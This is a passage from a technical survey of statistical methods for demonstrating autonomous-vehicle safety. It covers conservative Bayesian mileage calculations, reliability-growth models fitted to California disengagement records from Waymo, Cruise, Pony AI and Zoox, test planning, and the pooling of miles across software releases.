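- It puts all of the probability θ exactly at the goal ε. Of all the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean record least likely, so the claim gains the least from it.
- It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above H. Of all the rates that would make the claim false, this one makes a clean record most likely.

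Nothing lies between ε and H, because any probability there would support the claim. After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are:

θ / (1 − θ) × e^((H − ε)n)

Setting these odds equal to c / (1 − c), where c is the required confidence, and solving for n gives:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (H − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. At 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 69 million miles when prior confidence is strong (θ = 0.9), a quarter of RAND's 275 million. Weak prior confidence (θ = 0.1) raises the requirement to 476 million miles, nearly three quarters more than RAND's figure.

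| Prior confidence in the goal | Goal: 100 times safer | Goal: 10 times safer | Goal: twice as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 524 million | 943 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 300 million | 540 million |
| 80% | 144 million | 159 million | 286 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 76 million | 137 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The required mileage depends much more on the confidence θ than on how ambitious the goal is. Changing the goal from 100 times safer to 10 times safer adds only about 10 percent to the mileage. An assessor who is already 95 percent sure that the fleet meets the goal needs no road test, and one who is 90 percent sure needs only enough driving to double the odds that it does. A developer who persuades the assessor to raise θ from 80 to 90 percent halves the required mileage.

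The shorter test is also easier for a good fleet to pass. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has a 69 percent chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, compared with 22 percent for 275 million miles. But the test gives little protection if θ is too high. Suppose that a regulator accepts a θ of 90 percent from many developers, but only half of their fleets meet the goal and the other half are no safer than human drivers. About a third of the fleets that pass would then be no safer than human drivers, instead of the intended one in twenty.

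The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however many miles the fleet drives, because the stated belief allows all of the probability θ to sit exactly at ε. An assessor who has stated only a belief that a fleet is at least twice as safe as human drivers can never conclude that it is three times as safe, even after a trillion miles without a death. The method can support claims slightly weaker than the goal, but they take many miles. With θ = 0.9, a claim within about a third of the goal takes more miles than an ordinary confidence bound would.

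Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior depends on the question. Suppose that, after a billion miles without a death, an assessor wants the expected death rate instead of the confidence that the rate is below the human one. The two-point prior above gives 0.011 deaths per 100 million miles. The worst prior for this question has its second point elsewhere and gives 0.015, so an assessor who reused the first prior would understate the expected rate by about a quarter.

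### What a death does to the calculation

A death changes the worst prior. The assessor now has to state a third number, a floor below which the death rate cannot lie. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death per million billion miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail catastrophically even if the software is perfect. The worst prior then has the probability θ at this floor instead of at the goal. A fleet with so low a death rate would almost never have killed anyone, so the death counts heavily against the fleet being safe.

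If the fleet has caused k deaths and f is the floor, the required distance is approximately:

n = (k × ln(H / f) + ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)]) / H

The goal no longer appears in the formula. With θ = 0.9 and one death, the fleet needs 1.56 billion miles to show that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. If the death comes just as the fleet completes its 69 million miles, it has to drive about 1.49 billion more without another death. Under the ordinary Poisson bound, a first death adds only 160 million miles.

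Few fleets would be likely to cover the extra distance without a second death. The chance would be 20 percent for a fleet ten times safer than human drivers, and about 1 in 3,000 for a fleet only twice as safe.

A longer clean record does not make a death easier to recover from, because the record will have supported a stricter claim, which is harder to restore. After a billion miles without a death, the fleet could claim a rate of 0.086 deaths per 100 million miles. If a death then occurred, the fleet would need almost 16 billion more miles to restore that claim. The additional mileage required levels off at about 9.2 billion miles, but only for fleets that have already driven around 100 billion.

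Zhao and colleagues compared their method with others in two cases, one with 43 deaths and one with a single death. The table gives their results in miles.

| Method | 43 deaths, bound of 0.872 per 100 million miles | 1 death, bound of 0.412 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 4.97 billion | 243 million |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 948 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 0.9 | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

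The first row appears to measure something different from the others. The Bayesian rows give the miles needed to show that the death rate is below 0.872 or 0.412. The classical figures match RAND's formula for the much easier task of showing that a fleet whose *true* rate is 0.872 or 0.412 has a rate below the human rate of 1.09.

For a fair comparison, the classical row should contain the exact Poisson bounds, which are the same as the figures for the uniform prior. After a single death, the conservative method then needs 3.4 times as many miles as the classical one, not the 16 times implied by the printed figures. With 43 deaths it needs 12 times as many, or 78.9 billion miles. A fleet with 43 deaths over that distance would have an observed rate of 0.054 per 100 million miles, a sixteenth of the bound being tested.

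These large numbers depend heavily on the floor. At the floor of one death per million billion miles, a fleet that did all the driving in the United States would kill one person every 300 years. Zhao and colleagues say that an assessor should estimate the floor from accident statistics, and burst tyres alone probably justify a higher one. Raising the floor to one death per trillion miles, or about three deaths a year for the same amount of driving, cuts the distance needed after one death from 1.56 billion miles to 920 million. With no floor, the distance is infinite, because the worst prior would then assign probability θ to a fleet that never kills anyone, and a single death rules that fleet out.

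Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found the same collapse in a more general setting. They studied software that responds to separate demands, such as the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, and asked how likely it is to handle its next demands correctly. If the assessor's stated beliefs are too coarse, any failure reduces the guaranteed probability to zero, however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad don't consider this too pessimistic, because in their view it shows that the assessor never had the evidence to exclude very unreliable software.

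They also calculated how much more testing a cautious assessor needs. To be 99 percent sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who is willing to state only a rough outline of the same prior needs 46,861. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

After its car kills someone, a developer will usually want to fix the fault and start counting miles again. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that a more cautious assessor would keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing.

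The newest work makes recovery look even harder. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Distinguishing between these two kinds of failure makes no difference to the result of the calculation while there are no failures, but it makes an enormous difference after one.

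If the log records only that the monitor failed, the assessor's confidence can recover after a moderate number of further successes. If the log also records the type of failure, and the assessor has set a lower bound only on the total failure rate, confidence drops to zero and never recovers. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow that a reliable monitor never fails in that way, so one such failure rules the reliable monitor out. Setting a separate lower bound for each type makes recovery possible but slow. If a failure occurs after about 900 billion correct decisions, restoring confidence takes about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as when the type is unknown.

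Salako and Muhammad count the monitor's decisions and do not convert them to miles, but the same logic applies to different kinds of death. An assessor may have good evidence for a floor on the overall death rate but none for a floor on, say, the rate at which the cars kill pedestrians.

### When the miles are not independent

The calculations so far assume that what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt this. In their model, the probability of a failure can depend on whether the previous mile contained one, so failures and successes may come in runs. This could happen because a sudden change in driving conditions causes several mistakes in a row, or because the test happens to include only easy miles.

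The assessor states a probability φ that the miles are positively correlated in this way. The worst case is then a fleet slightly more dangerous than human drivers whose miles all turn out alike, so that its first mile determines the rest. Such a fleet would almost certainly have a clean record, however far it drove. For a test without deaths, the confidence that the fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers becomes approximately:

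θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ − φ)e^(−Hn) + φ)

The last term in the denominator does not shrink as the miles accumulate, so more driving cannot remove this doubt. For the same assessor, who is 90 percent confident that a fleet is 100 times safer than human drivers, the distance needed for 95 percent confidence rises from 69 million miles to 82 million if φ is 1 percent, and to 207 million if φ is 4 percent. Above about 4.5 percent, no clean record is long enough.

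Salako and Zhao pointed out that a very long clean record eventually lowers confidence. With φ at 1 percent, confidence rises to about 99 percent, then declines, and falls below 95 percent again after about 14 billion miles. By then even a fleet that met the goal would have caused 1.6 deaths on average, so a record with none makes it more credible that the miles are all alike or that the test somehow misses failures. This decline matters much less than the ceiling on confidence. It hardly affects a claim about the human death rate in practice, because the fleet would have reached 95 percent confidence more than 14 billion miles earlier.

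A few deaths can remove the ceiling on confidence, because they show that not every mile has the same outcome. Confidence can then approach 100 percent in the long run, although each death greatly increases the number of test miles needed. The ceiling also doesn't apply to software that might be free of faults, since a perfect system would explain an endless clean record. Salako and Zhao allow for this possibility in simple reactor protection systems but not in autonomous vehicles.

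Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure probability. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are certainly independent, the 99 percent upper bound is 0.000047 per test. A prior doubt of 0.35 percent about independence raises the bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. Their model links each mile only to the one before, so it does not describe a hard winter or a faulty update that affects a whole fleet for weeks. Salako and Zhao leave longer-lasting dependence for future work.

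### Where 90 percent confidence could come from

The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million is only as reliable as the evidence for θ. Road testing could hardly supply that evidence, because an ordinary confidence bound would require 21 billion miles without a death to show with 90 percent confidence that a fleet is 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor must therefore find, before the test begins, evidence equivalent to about 300 times the miles driven in the test.

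Zhao and colleagues propose basing the starting value of θ on the vehicle's design. The main driving software relies on machine learning, so engineers train it on examples instead of writing out its rules, and nobody can yet prove it correct. But a vehicle can carry a separate safety subsystem with a much simpler job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. If this subsystem does not depend on machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. An assessor could then find what fraction of earlier systems that passed similar verification turned out, after long use, to be free of dangerous faults. That fraction, reduced somewhat for caution, would be the starting value, and simulated driving without failures could raise it.

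The weak point is that such a subsystem may not be able to do enough alone. It has to perceive the road to recognise when the car is in danger, and Salako and Muhammad cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets which found that detection errors persisted. A simpler subsystem that avoids machine learning may be easier to verify but may also notice fewer dangers. A subsystem's success also depends on the main software. As Zhao and colleagues point out, changing that software changes the kinds of emergency the subsystem has to handle, so a subsystem that protected one version well may protect the next one less well.

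The 2019 paper says that finding support for sufficiently strong priors "remains an unsolved problem", and the 2020 version says it needs investigation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to assembling safety arguments, adopts the method and says it could make the required amount of testing feasible, but only for an assessor who already has relatively high confidence.

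Later work offers some ways to build that confidence. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, argue that mass deployment needs a basis for confidence other than extensive driving, because developers cannot practically do enough of it. They model a journey as a random sequence of states, such as driving fast through a junction or braking for a hazard, and calculate how often a missed hazard would lead to an accident. Recordings of human drivers supply the frequency of hazards, and tests of the perception system can supply the chance of missing one. The model can then predict an accident rate before the fleet has driven far. But it includes only hazards that call for braking, and an assessor would still have to decide how far to trust it before turning its prediction into a θ.

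Salako and Muhammad suggest formal interviews with experts, which US regulators have used to estimate risks at nuclear power stations when data were scarce. These interviews let others inspect the experts' reasoning and reduce some biases. They do not uncover a correct value of θ, and Salako and Muhammad advise repeating the calculation with every defensible value. For θ between 80 and 90 percent and a goal of 100 times safer, the result would range from 69 to 144 million miles.

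A more modest goal would be easier to defend. An assessor who was 90 percent confident that a fleet was twice as safe as human drivers would need 137 million miles without a death, half of RAND's figure. The hypothetical fleet of 100 cars could drive that far in a little over six years, compared with about three years for 69 million miles and 12.5 for 275 million. But a fleet only twice as safe would have a 53 percent chance of causing at least one death over that distance, and the conservative calculation would then require more than a billion further miles.

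Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, who helped develop the method, would let the evidence build up during a gradual release, which they call "confidence bootstrapping". A developer begins with a small fleet, for which even a cautious calculation gives a good chance of driving the next stretch without an accident. Each safe stretch then justifies a larger fleet or a longer next stretch. This limits the danger to the public while confidence is low, but most of the evidence still comes from cars that are already sharing the road with the public.

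## Reliability-growth models and their test on disengagement records

The Poisson bounds and the Bayesian calculations both assume that the software doesn't change during testing. But developers keep changing it, often in response to problems on the road, and failures usually become rarer as they do. Reliability-growth models use this decline to predict future failure rates.

The reasoning behind reliability-growth models comes from software debugging. A new program contains an unknown number of faults. When one causes a failure, engineers find and fix it, and the program runs until the next failure. If the fixes work, fewer faults remain, so the gaps between failures tend to lengthen. If a fleet's first four gaps were 100, 150, 225 and 340 miles, the next might be about 500 miles. Real gaps are far less regular, so a model gives a probability distribution for the length of the next gap.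 Analysts often quote the median, which the next gap has an even chance of exceeding.

### The main models

N(n) is the number of failures expected in the first n miles, and its slope is the current failure rate. The other letters in the table are constants that the analyst estimates from the record.

| Model | Expected failures, N(n) | Current rate per mile | Assumption about faults |
|---|---|---|---|
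| Power law (Duane, Crow) | k × n^(1−a) | (1 − a) × k × n^(−a) | The supply of faults never runs out |
| Goel-Okumoto | K × (1 − e^(−bn)) | K × b × e^(−bn) | There are K faults on average, all equally likely to show themselves |
| Musa-Okumoto | ln(1 + r₀dn) / d | r₀ / (1 + r₀dn) | Each fix lowers the failure rate by the same percentage |

These models keep the Poisson assumption that failures are independent but let the rate change. The chance of driving from mile n₁ to mile n₂ without a failure is e^(−[N(n₂) − N(n₁)]), which reduces to the earlier formula when the rate is constant.

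The power law is based on an observation from 1964, when J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the cumulative failure rates of several kinds of machine against operating time on logarithmic scales and found that they lay along straight lines. Larry Crow later turned this pattern into a Poisson model. The exponent a determines how fast the failure rate falls. If a is 0.5, the rate falls by a factor of 3.2 with every tenfold increase in miles, and if a is zero, it stays constant.

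Goel-Okumoto is more optimistic, because its failure rate falls exponentially and the software eventually becomes perfect. In Musa-Okumoto, each fix lowers the failure rate by less than the one before. Suppose both models fit a record in which the failure rate halves over the first million miles. Between one million and ten million miles, the rate then falls by a further factor of 512 under Goel-Okumoto but only 5.5 under Musa-Okumoto. Curves that look similar over the existing data can therefore give very different forecasts.

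All three curves fall smoothly, as if every fix worked. The Littlewood-Verrall model allows for fixes that achieve nothing or even make the software worse. It draws the failure rate for each gap between failures at random from a distribution that shifts towards lower rates as fixes accumulate, so the software still tends to improve.

### Projecting the death rate

Suppose that a fleet is ten times as deadly as human drivers when it has driven 10 million miles, and that its death rate follows a power law from the start. If H is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet's rate after n miles is:

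10H × (n / 10 million)^(−a)

This falls to H when n reaches 10 million × 10^(1/a). By then the fleet will have caused Hn / (1 − a) deaths on average.

| Exponent a | Miles to reach the human rate | Deaths by then | Deaths human drivers would cause over the same miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 268 million | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 billion | 22 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 21.5 billion | 335 | 235 |

Changing the exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 multiplies the distance by 80. The exponent has to be estimated from data, and there are too few deaths to estimate it well. At 10 million miles, when a forecast would be most useful, the fleet would have caused 3.6 deaths on average if the exponent were 0.7, 2.2 if it were 0.5 and 1.6 if it were 0.3. These averages are so close that a count of two or three deaths could not show which exponent is right.

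The projection forecasts when the fleet will reach the human fatality rate, but it does not demonstrate that the fleet has reached it. With an exponent of 0.5, by the time the fleet's current software matches human drivers, the fleet has caused twice as many deaths as they would have over the same miles. Only the fitted curve then supports the claim that the latest software is better than the fleet's total record.

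Even if the power law is exactly right, 22 deaths are too few to estimate the current rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 1.8 times the human rate. The fleet would have to drive about 2.3 billion miles to have a 50 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that its current rate was below the human rate.

A developer who does not want to rely on the curve has to stop changing the software and test a single release. With the same exponent, the software would become twice as safe as human drivers after 4 billion miles. A constant-rate test of that release, with 80 percent power, would take another 1.78 billion miles.

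### Why later improvements take longer

Tests of older software provide some evidence on realistic exponents. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) applied a growth model to the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the system had run for 6,380 units of time and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate was 1,054. Testing time had increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure had less than quadrupled. If mean time to failure grows as a power of testing time, these figures give an exponent of about 0.53, close to the middle row of the table above.

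One program is weak evidence about cars, but Littlewood and Strigini wrote that they had consistently seen the same diminishing returns in their own work. They explained that some faults cause failures more often than others, and engineers usually find and fix those early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the software less.

Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A car driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover about 1.1 billion miles in that time. A dozen such faults would together equal the human death rate if every error killed someone. A fleet would have to drive about a billion miles on average to find any particular one of them. A better growth model would not reduce that distance, because these faults produce so few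 failures to learn from.

A worst-case calculation avoids choosing a curve. SaRS's *Software Reliability Evaluation*, a chapter in a British manual on the reliability of defence equipment, describes a theory that limits the failure rate using only the initial number of faults. It assumes that each fault causes failures at a fixed but unknown rate. A fault with rate λ has a probability e^(−λn) of remaining hidden for n miles, so it adds λe^(−λn) to the expected failure rate afterwards. This quantity is greatest when λ is 1/n. A larger fault would probably have shown itself already, and a smaller one would do less harm. With K faults, the expected failure rate after n miles is therefore at most:

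K / (e × n)

If software starts with 10 faults that can kill, this limit falls to the human death rate after about 340 million miles. With 100 such faults, it takes 3.4 billion. The calculation assumes that engineers fix each fault perfectly as soon as it appears and that driving conditions stay the same. It also requires a figure for K, the starting number of faults, but it isn't clear what would count as one fault in a system that learned to drive from examples.

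### Forecasting Waymo's disengagements

Growth models need many failures, so researchers have mostly tried them on disengagements, in which control passes from the automated system to a human test driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require companies testing on the state's roads to report their disengagements and mileage every year.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to tests that include failures. They also applied eight growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports, which contained 528 disengagements. After each disengagement, the models predicted the distance to the next one using only the distances between earlier ones. The researchers could therefore compare every forecast with the actual distance, which is a much harder test than checking how well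 a curve fits the data used to build it.

The reports gave only monthly totals, but the models needed the miles between consecutive disengagements. The researchers placed each month's disengagements at random over that month's miles, as a Poisson process would, and repeated this to see how much the results changed. This method preserves the trend from month to month but removes any clustering within a month. With about ten disengagements a month, most of the individual gaps came from the random draws. The forecasts therefore tested whether the models could follow Waymo's long-term trend, but not whether disengagements occur independently over a few days.

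Goel-Okumoto gave the longest forecasts of the next gap, while Littlewood-Verrall and a related model by Littlewood gave shorter ones. To find out which models were biased, the researchers checked each one's calibration. If a model is well calibrated, half of the gaps turn out shorter than its median forecast, and a tenth turn out shorter than its 10th-percentile forecast. A calibration plot makes this comparison for every probability, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and Musa-Okumoto came closest to the diagonal.

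The researchers then recalibrated the models, using each one's past errors to correct its next forecast. Suppose a model gives a median of 10,000 miles for the next gap, but 70 percent of earlier gaps were shorter than the medians it gave for them. Recalibration lowers the new median to a distance that the next gap has an even chance of exceeding, based on the model's past errors. Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, although it made Musa-Okumoto slightly too pessimistic.

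A well-calibrated model can still give vague or badly timed predictions, so the researchers also compared models in pairs by the probability density each had assigned to the observed distances between disengagements. After the 400th disengagement, four of the recalibrated models were about equally accurate, and all four were better than Goel-Okumoto. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. In a Poisson process the mean is 1.44 times the median, so this corresponds to one disengagement every 10,000 to 11,500 miles.

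### Trends at four companies

From December 2017, California's reports gave the date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used two years of these reports, up to November 2019, from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. Mileage was still reported monthly, so the paper spread each car's miles evenly over the days of the month. Its models describe disengagements per thousand miles as a function of the calendar date, not of the miles driven so far.

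They fitted three simple curves, the Musa-Okumoto, Weibull and Gompertz. The Weibull curve adds a third constant to Goel-Okumoto so that the improvement can speed up or slow down. The Gompertz curve allows the rate to rise before it falls. As a check, they also fitted a spline, a flexible curve whose only restriction is that the cumulative number of disengagements cannot decrease, and drew a 95 percent confidence band around it. They accepted a simple curve as consistent with the data if it stayed inside the band.

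By this check, all three simple curves fit the Waymo, Cruise and Zoox records acceptably, but none fit Pony AI's well. Disengagement rates appeared to fall at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI and stay constant at Zoox. Hong and colleagues concluded that autonomous vehicles had become more reliable overall during the two years.

The paper's own simulations showed that the check is weak for small fleets. The band was too narrow with few vehicles and came close to its stated 95 percent confidence only above about 200 vehicles. Only Cruise's fleet was larger than that. The data also did not show which of the simple curves was best. On a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants, the three curves for Waymo were less than one point apart, while the spline was about 13 points better than any of them. Waymo's record evidently had features that none of the simple curves captured.

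Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) give a less encouraging picture of the same data in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They took the cleaned records from a public repository described in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), added up each company's disengagements by month, and estimated a steady percentage change per month. For Waymo, the variance of the monthly counts around that trend was twice what a Poisson process would produce, and for Pony AI it was three times, so they widened the margins of error to match.

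| | Waymo | Cruise | Pony AI | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 123 | 304 | 23 | 32 |
| Miles | 2.71 million | 1.28 million | 191,000 | 98,000 |
| Disengagements | 224 | 154 | 43 | 58 |
| Miles per disengagement | 12,100 | 8,300 | 4,400 | 1,700 |
| Best simple curve (Hong and colleagues) | Gompertz | Gompertz | Weibull | Musa-Okumoto, at a constant rate |
| Monthly change in rate (Pan and colleagues) | −2.1% | −7.0% | −13.6% | +0.8% |
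| 95% confidence interval for the change | −5.1% to +1.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% | −20.4% to −6.2% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI were clearly improving, but Waymo's trend was indistinguishable from zero. The interval for its change in disengagement rate over two years runs from a 72 percent fall to a 28 percent rise. Hong and colleagues' fitted curve helps explain the difference. Although they describe Waymo's rate as falling, their published constants give a rate that rises from about 0.076 to 0.094 disengagements per thousand miles over the first eight months and then falls to 0.056. Fitting a steady monthly trend largely averages out the rise and the fall.

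Pony AI's improvement is less certain than its interval suggests. All of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little, so its starting rate was high, at about 10 per thousand miles.

Hong and colleagues found almost no difference between the cars within each fleet after adjusting for mileage. The extra variation that Pan and colleagues found therefore probably came from conditions that changed for many cars at once, such as new routes or new software. Shared variation of this kind makes the standard mileages from the Poisson model too low.

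### Planning a test with a growth model

Growth models can also help a developer decide how long to run a test. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) used Waymo's disengagements from the same two years as prior evidence and looked for the best combination of test length and allowed number of disengagements. They balanced the consumer's risk, which is the probability that a fleet that passes is not good enough, against the producer's risk, which is the probability that a fleet that fails is good enough.

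In their first example, the disengagement rate has stopped falling and each car drives 210 miles a day. A rate above one disengagement per 13,100 miles is unacceptable, and a rate below one per 16,200 miles is good. One plan takes 1,302 vehicle-days, or about 273,000 miles, and allows 21 disengagements. It has a consumer's risk of 8.6 percent and a producer's risk of 9.9 percent, and the fleet has a 76 percent chance of passing. A shorter plan of 965 vehicle-days allows 15 disengagements and has the same consumer's risk, but its producer's risk is 13.8 percent.

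The consumer's risk is only 8.6 percent because Waymo's earlier record had already made an unacceptable disengagement rate unlikely. A fleet exactly at the unacceptable rate would have about 21 disengagements in 1,302 vehicle-days, so it would pass the longer test 57 percent of the time. Relying on the earlier record is reasonable for a company extending its own testing, but a regulator who did not trust that record would need a much stricter test.

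Their second example assumes that the software keeps improving along a Weibull curve. The developer wants to show that five cars, each driving 200 miles a day, will average less than one disengagement per 15,200 miles over the next two years. One plan tests them for 157 days and allows 11 disengagements, with a consumer's risk of 12.6 percent and a 70 percent chance of passing. Testing for 252 days and allowing 19 disengagements raises the chance of passing to 81 percent with nearly the same consumer's risk. The shorter plan tests the cars for less than a quarter of the period that the claim covers, so the claim depends on the assumed curve for the rest.

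These tests are short because disengagements are common. If the first plan counted deaths instead of disengagements and used the human death rate as the limit, it would take 1.9 billion miles and allow 21 deaths. It would also need a prior as informative as the one Zheng and colleagues drew from 224 disengagements.

### What a falling disengagement rate leaves out

Hong and colleagues use disengagements as a proxy for the reliability of the driving software, partly because it is often hard to decide who was responsible for a collision. But disengagements have a serious weakness as a measure of safety, because a human helps decide when they happen. Zhao and colleagues point out that a nervous test driver may take over when the car would have handled the situation, or simply because the ride is uncomfortable. These takeovers add harmless disengagements to the record. In other cases, neither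 the driver nor the car notices a danger and the car avoids a crash only by luck, so a dangerous failure is missing from the record.

These errors may not cancel out or stay constant. As the car improves, its driver may trust it more, pay less attention, and miss dangers that the driver of an earlier version would have caught. The disengagement rate could then fall partly because supervision had become worse. Using the rate to judge safety would also reward a company for discouraging its drivers from intervening.

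Even if test drivers caught every danger, a forecast of disengagements would be of little use for estimating deaths without a reliable link between the two. Human drivers kill one person per 92 million miles. At their 2017–2019 rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 7,600 disengagements over that distance. To match human drivers, no more than one in 7,600 of those disengagements could have ended in a death if nobody had taken over. An assessor could reconstruct each one and judge whether it would have been fatal, but would need about 22,700 reconstructions, none of them fatal, to show with 95 percent confidence that the fraction was low enough. At one disengagement per 12,100 miles, collecting that many would take 275 million miles, the same distance as a test that counts deaths directly and records none. Using disengagements would therefore shorten the test only if the assessor could establish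 their link to deaths in some other way.

Another objection would apply even to a perfect record of dangerous failures. A safety decision concerns the latest release, which has the least data. An update can break the trend even after a model has made hundreds of accurate forecasts, and the model cannot reflect the change until the next failure. That delay would be fairly short for Waymo's disengagements, which came roughly 10,000 miles apart on average, but far longer for deaths. If an update made a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers, the fleet would still have an even chance of covering 6.4 million miles before the first death.

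Littlewood and Strigini had raised this objection about software in general. Most growth models assume that fixes are perfect or average out the occasional setback, but there is no limit to the harm that a bad fix can do. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the fix. They also calculated that an assessor with no earlier evidence who sees a program run for some time without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again. By this reasoning, 100 million miles without a death since the last update would give an even chance of another 100 million without one.

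All of these critics still see some use for growth models. Littlewood and Strigini thought that the models could often predict accurately when reliability targets were modest, and that analysts could learn from past forecasts which predictions to trust. Zhao and colleagues recommend them for planning road tests. A developer who expects one disengagement per 11,000 miles can arrange staff and cars to handle about nine in the next 100,000 miles. Pan and colleagues conclude from the four companies' records that Cruise and Pony AI had reason to continue testing as before, but that Waymo should have kept monitoring without reporting progress.

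A forecast could also help a developer choose when to freeze the software for a constant-rate test. Starting too early wastes miles, because a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers will probably fail the test. If the forecast is wrong, the developer loses time and money, but the test still protects the public.

The most ambitious use of a growth model would be to supply the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs before the test miles begin. Zhao and colleagues consider this an appropriate use of past trends. The model would have to forecast dangerous situations, so someone would first have to remove the harmless disengagements from the record and add the dangers that the drivers missed. Its forecasts would also have to be well calibrated at very high confidence levels, which researchers have rarely checked. Out of 528 forecasts, only about five gaps should fall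 outside a correct 99 percent limit, too few to show whether the limit actually holds 99 percent of the time or 98 percent.

### What California collects now

California has since stopped collecting the records behind all these studies. New rules replace disengagement reports with reports of more specific failures, as California DMV announced on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department's reasons are close to the researchers' objections. It wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports covered every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, it also criticized companies for reporting too many deactivations that had no bearing on safety.

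Companies testing with a driver must now report when the driver takes over because of a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The rules also expand reporting on immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A company's exact duties depend on its permit type and whether its vehicles need a driver, as the law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

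The new records should contain fewer harmless events, which would remove one obstacle to using growth models for safety. But analysts cannot join them directly to the old series, because a drop in the count could come from the narrower definition alone. Takeovers also still depend on a test driver's judgement, and they don't occur in cars without a driver. A growth model for driverless fleets would have to use events that don't depend on human intervention, such as collisions or hard braking, and researchers would have to test its forecasts again on those events.

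## Whether miles on old software and in old cities count for new ones

Suppose a fleet has driven 270 million miles without a death, but only the last 20 million on its current release. If all the miles count, the 95 percent upper bound on its death rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the human rate. If only the current release's miles count, the bound is 15, about 14 times the human rate, no matter how many miles earlier releases drove.

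Strictly, only the higher figure is valid, because a Poisson bound covers a single unchanged release. A growth model uses the whole history but assumes that software changes improve safety. The same choice arises when a fleet enters a new city, because its old miles were driven on different streets.

### Pooling releases

Most of Waymo's comparisons with human drivers combine all its driverless miles, regardless of software release. Waymo argues that splitting the record would reduce the comparison's statistical power, and that vehicle-safety researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology. IIHS, for example, often combines data on several manufacturers' automatic braking systems to estimate their overall effect.

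That precedent supports pooling miles to measure a technology's record so far. Pooled miles do not show that the latest version is safe, and Waymo does not use them for that. The company evaluates each new release against its own acceptance criteria before putting it on the road.

Pooling can hide a recent decline in safety. Suppose that earlier releases killed people at half the human rate over 250 million miles, and that the current release kills at three times the human rate but has driven only 20 million miles. The fleet would have caused about two deaths on average, and its pooled death rate would be nearly a third below the human rate. There would be a 52 percent chance that the current release had not yet killed anyone.

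Waymo points out that its mileage has grown quickly, so recent driving has more weight in the total. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a study for insurers, gives the company's mileage in its four largest markets at the end of 2025. Comparing that mileage with Waymo's figures for June 2026 implies that about 35 percent of the miles in those markets came from the latest six months. A six-month decline in safety would therefore noticeably affect the pooled rate, but one that began with last month's software release would not.

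For common events, a single release can soon drive enough miles to be assessed without data from other releases. Waymo's cars have 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. Over 20 million miles, a release with Waymo's rate would be in about 13 such crashes, while human drivers would be in about 75. But human drivers would cause only 0.2 deaths over the same distance, so a developer has a strong reason to pool miles from different releases when studying deaths.

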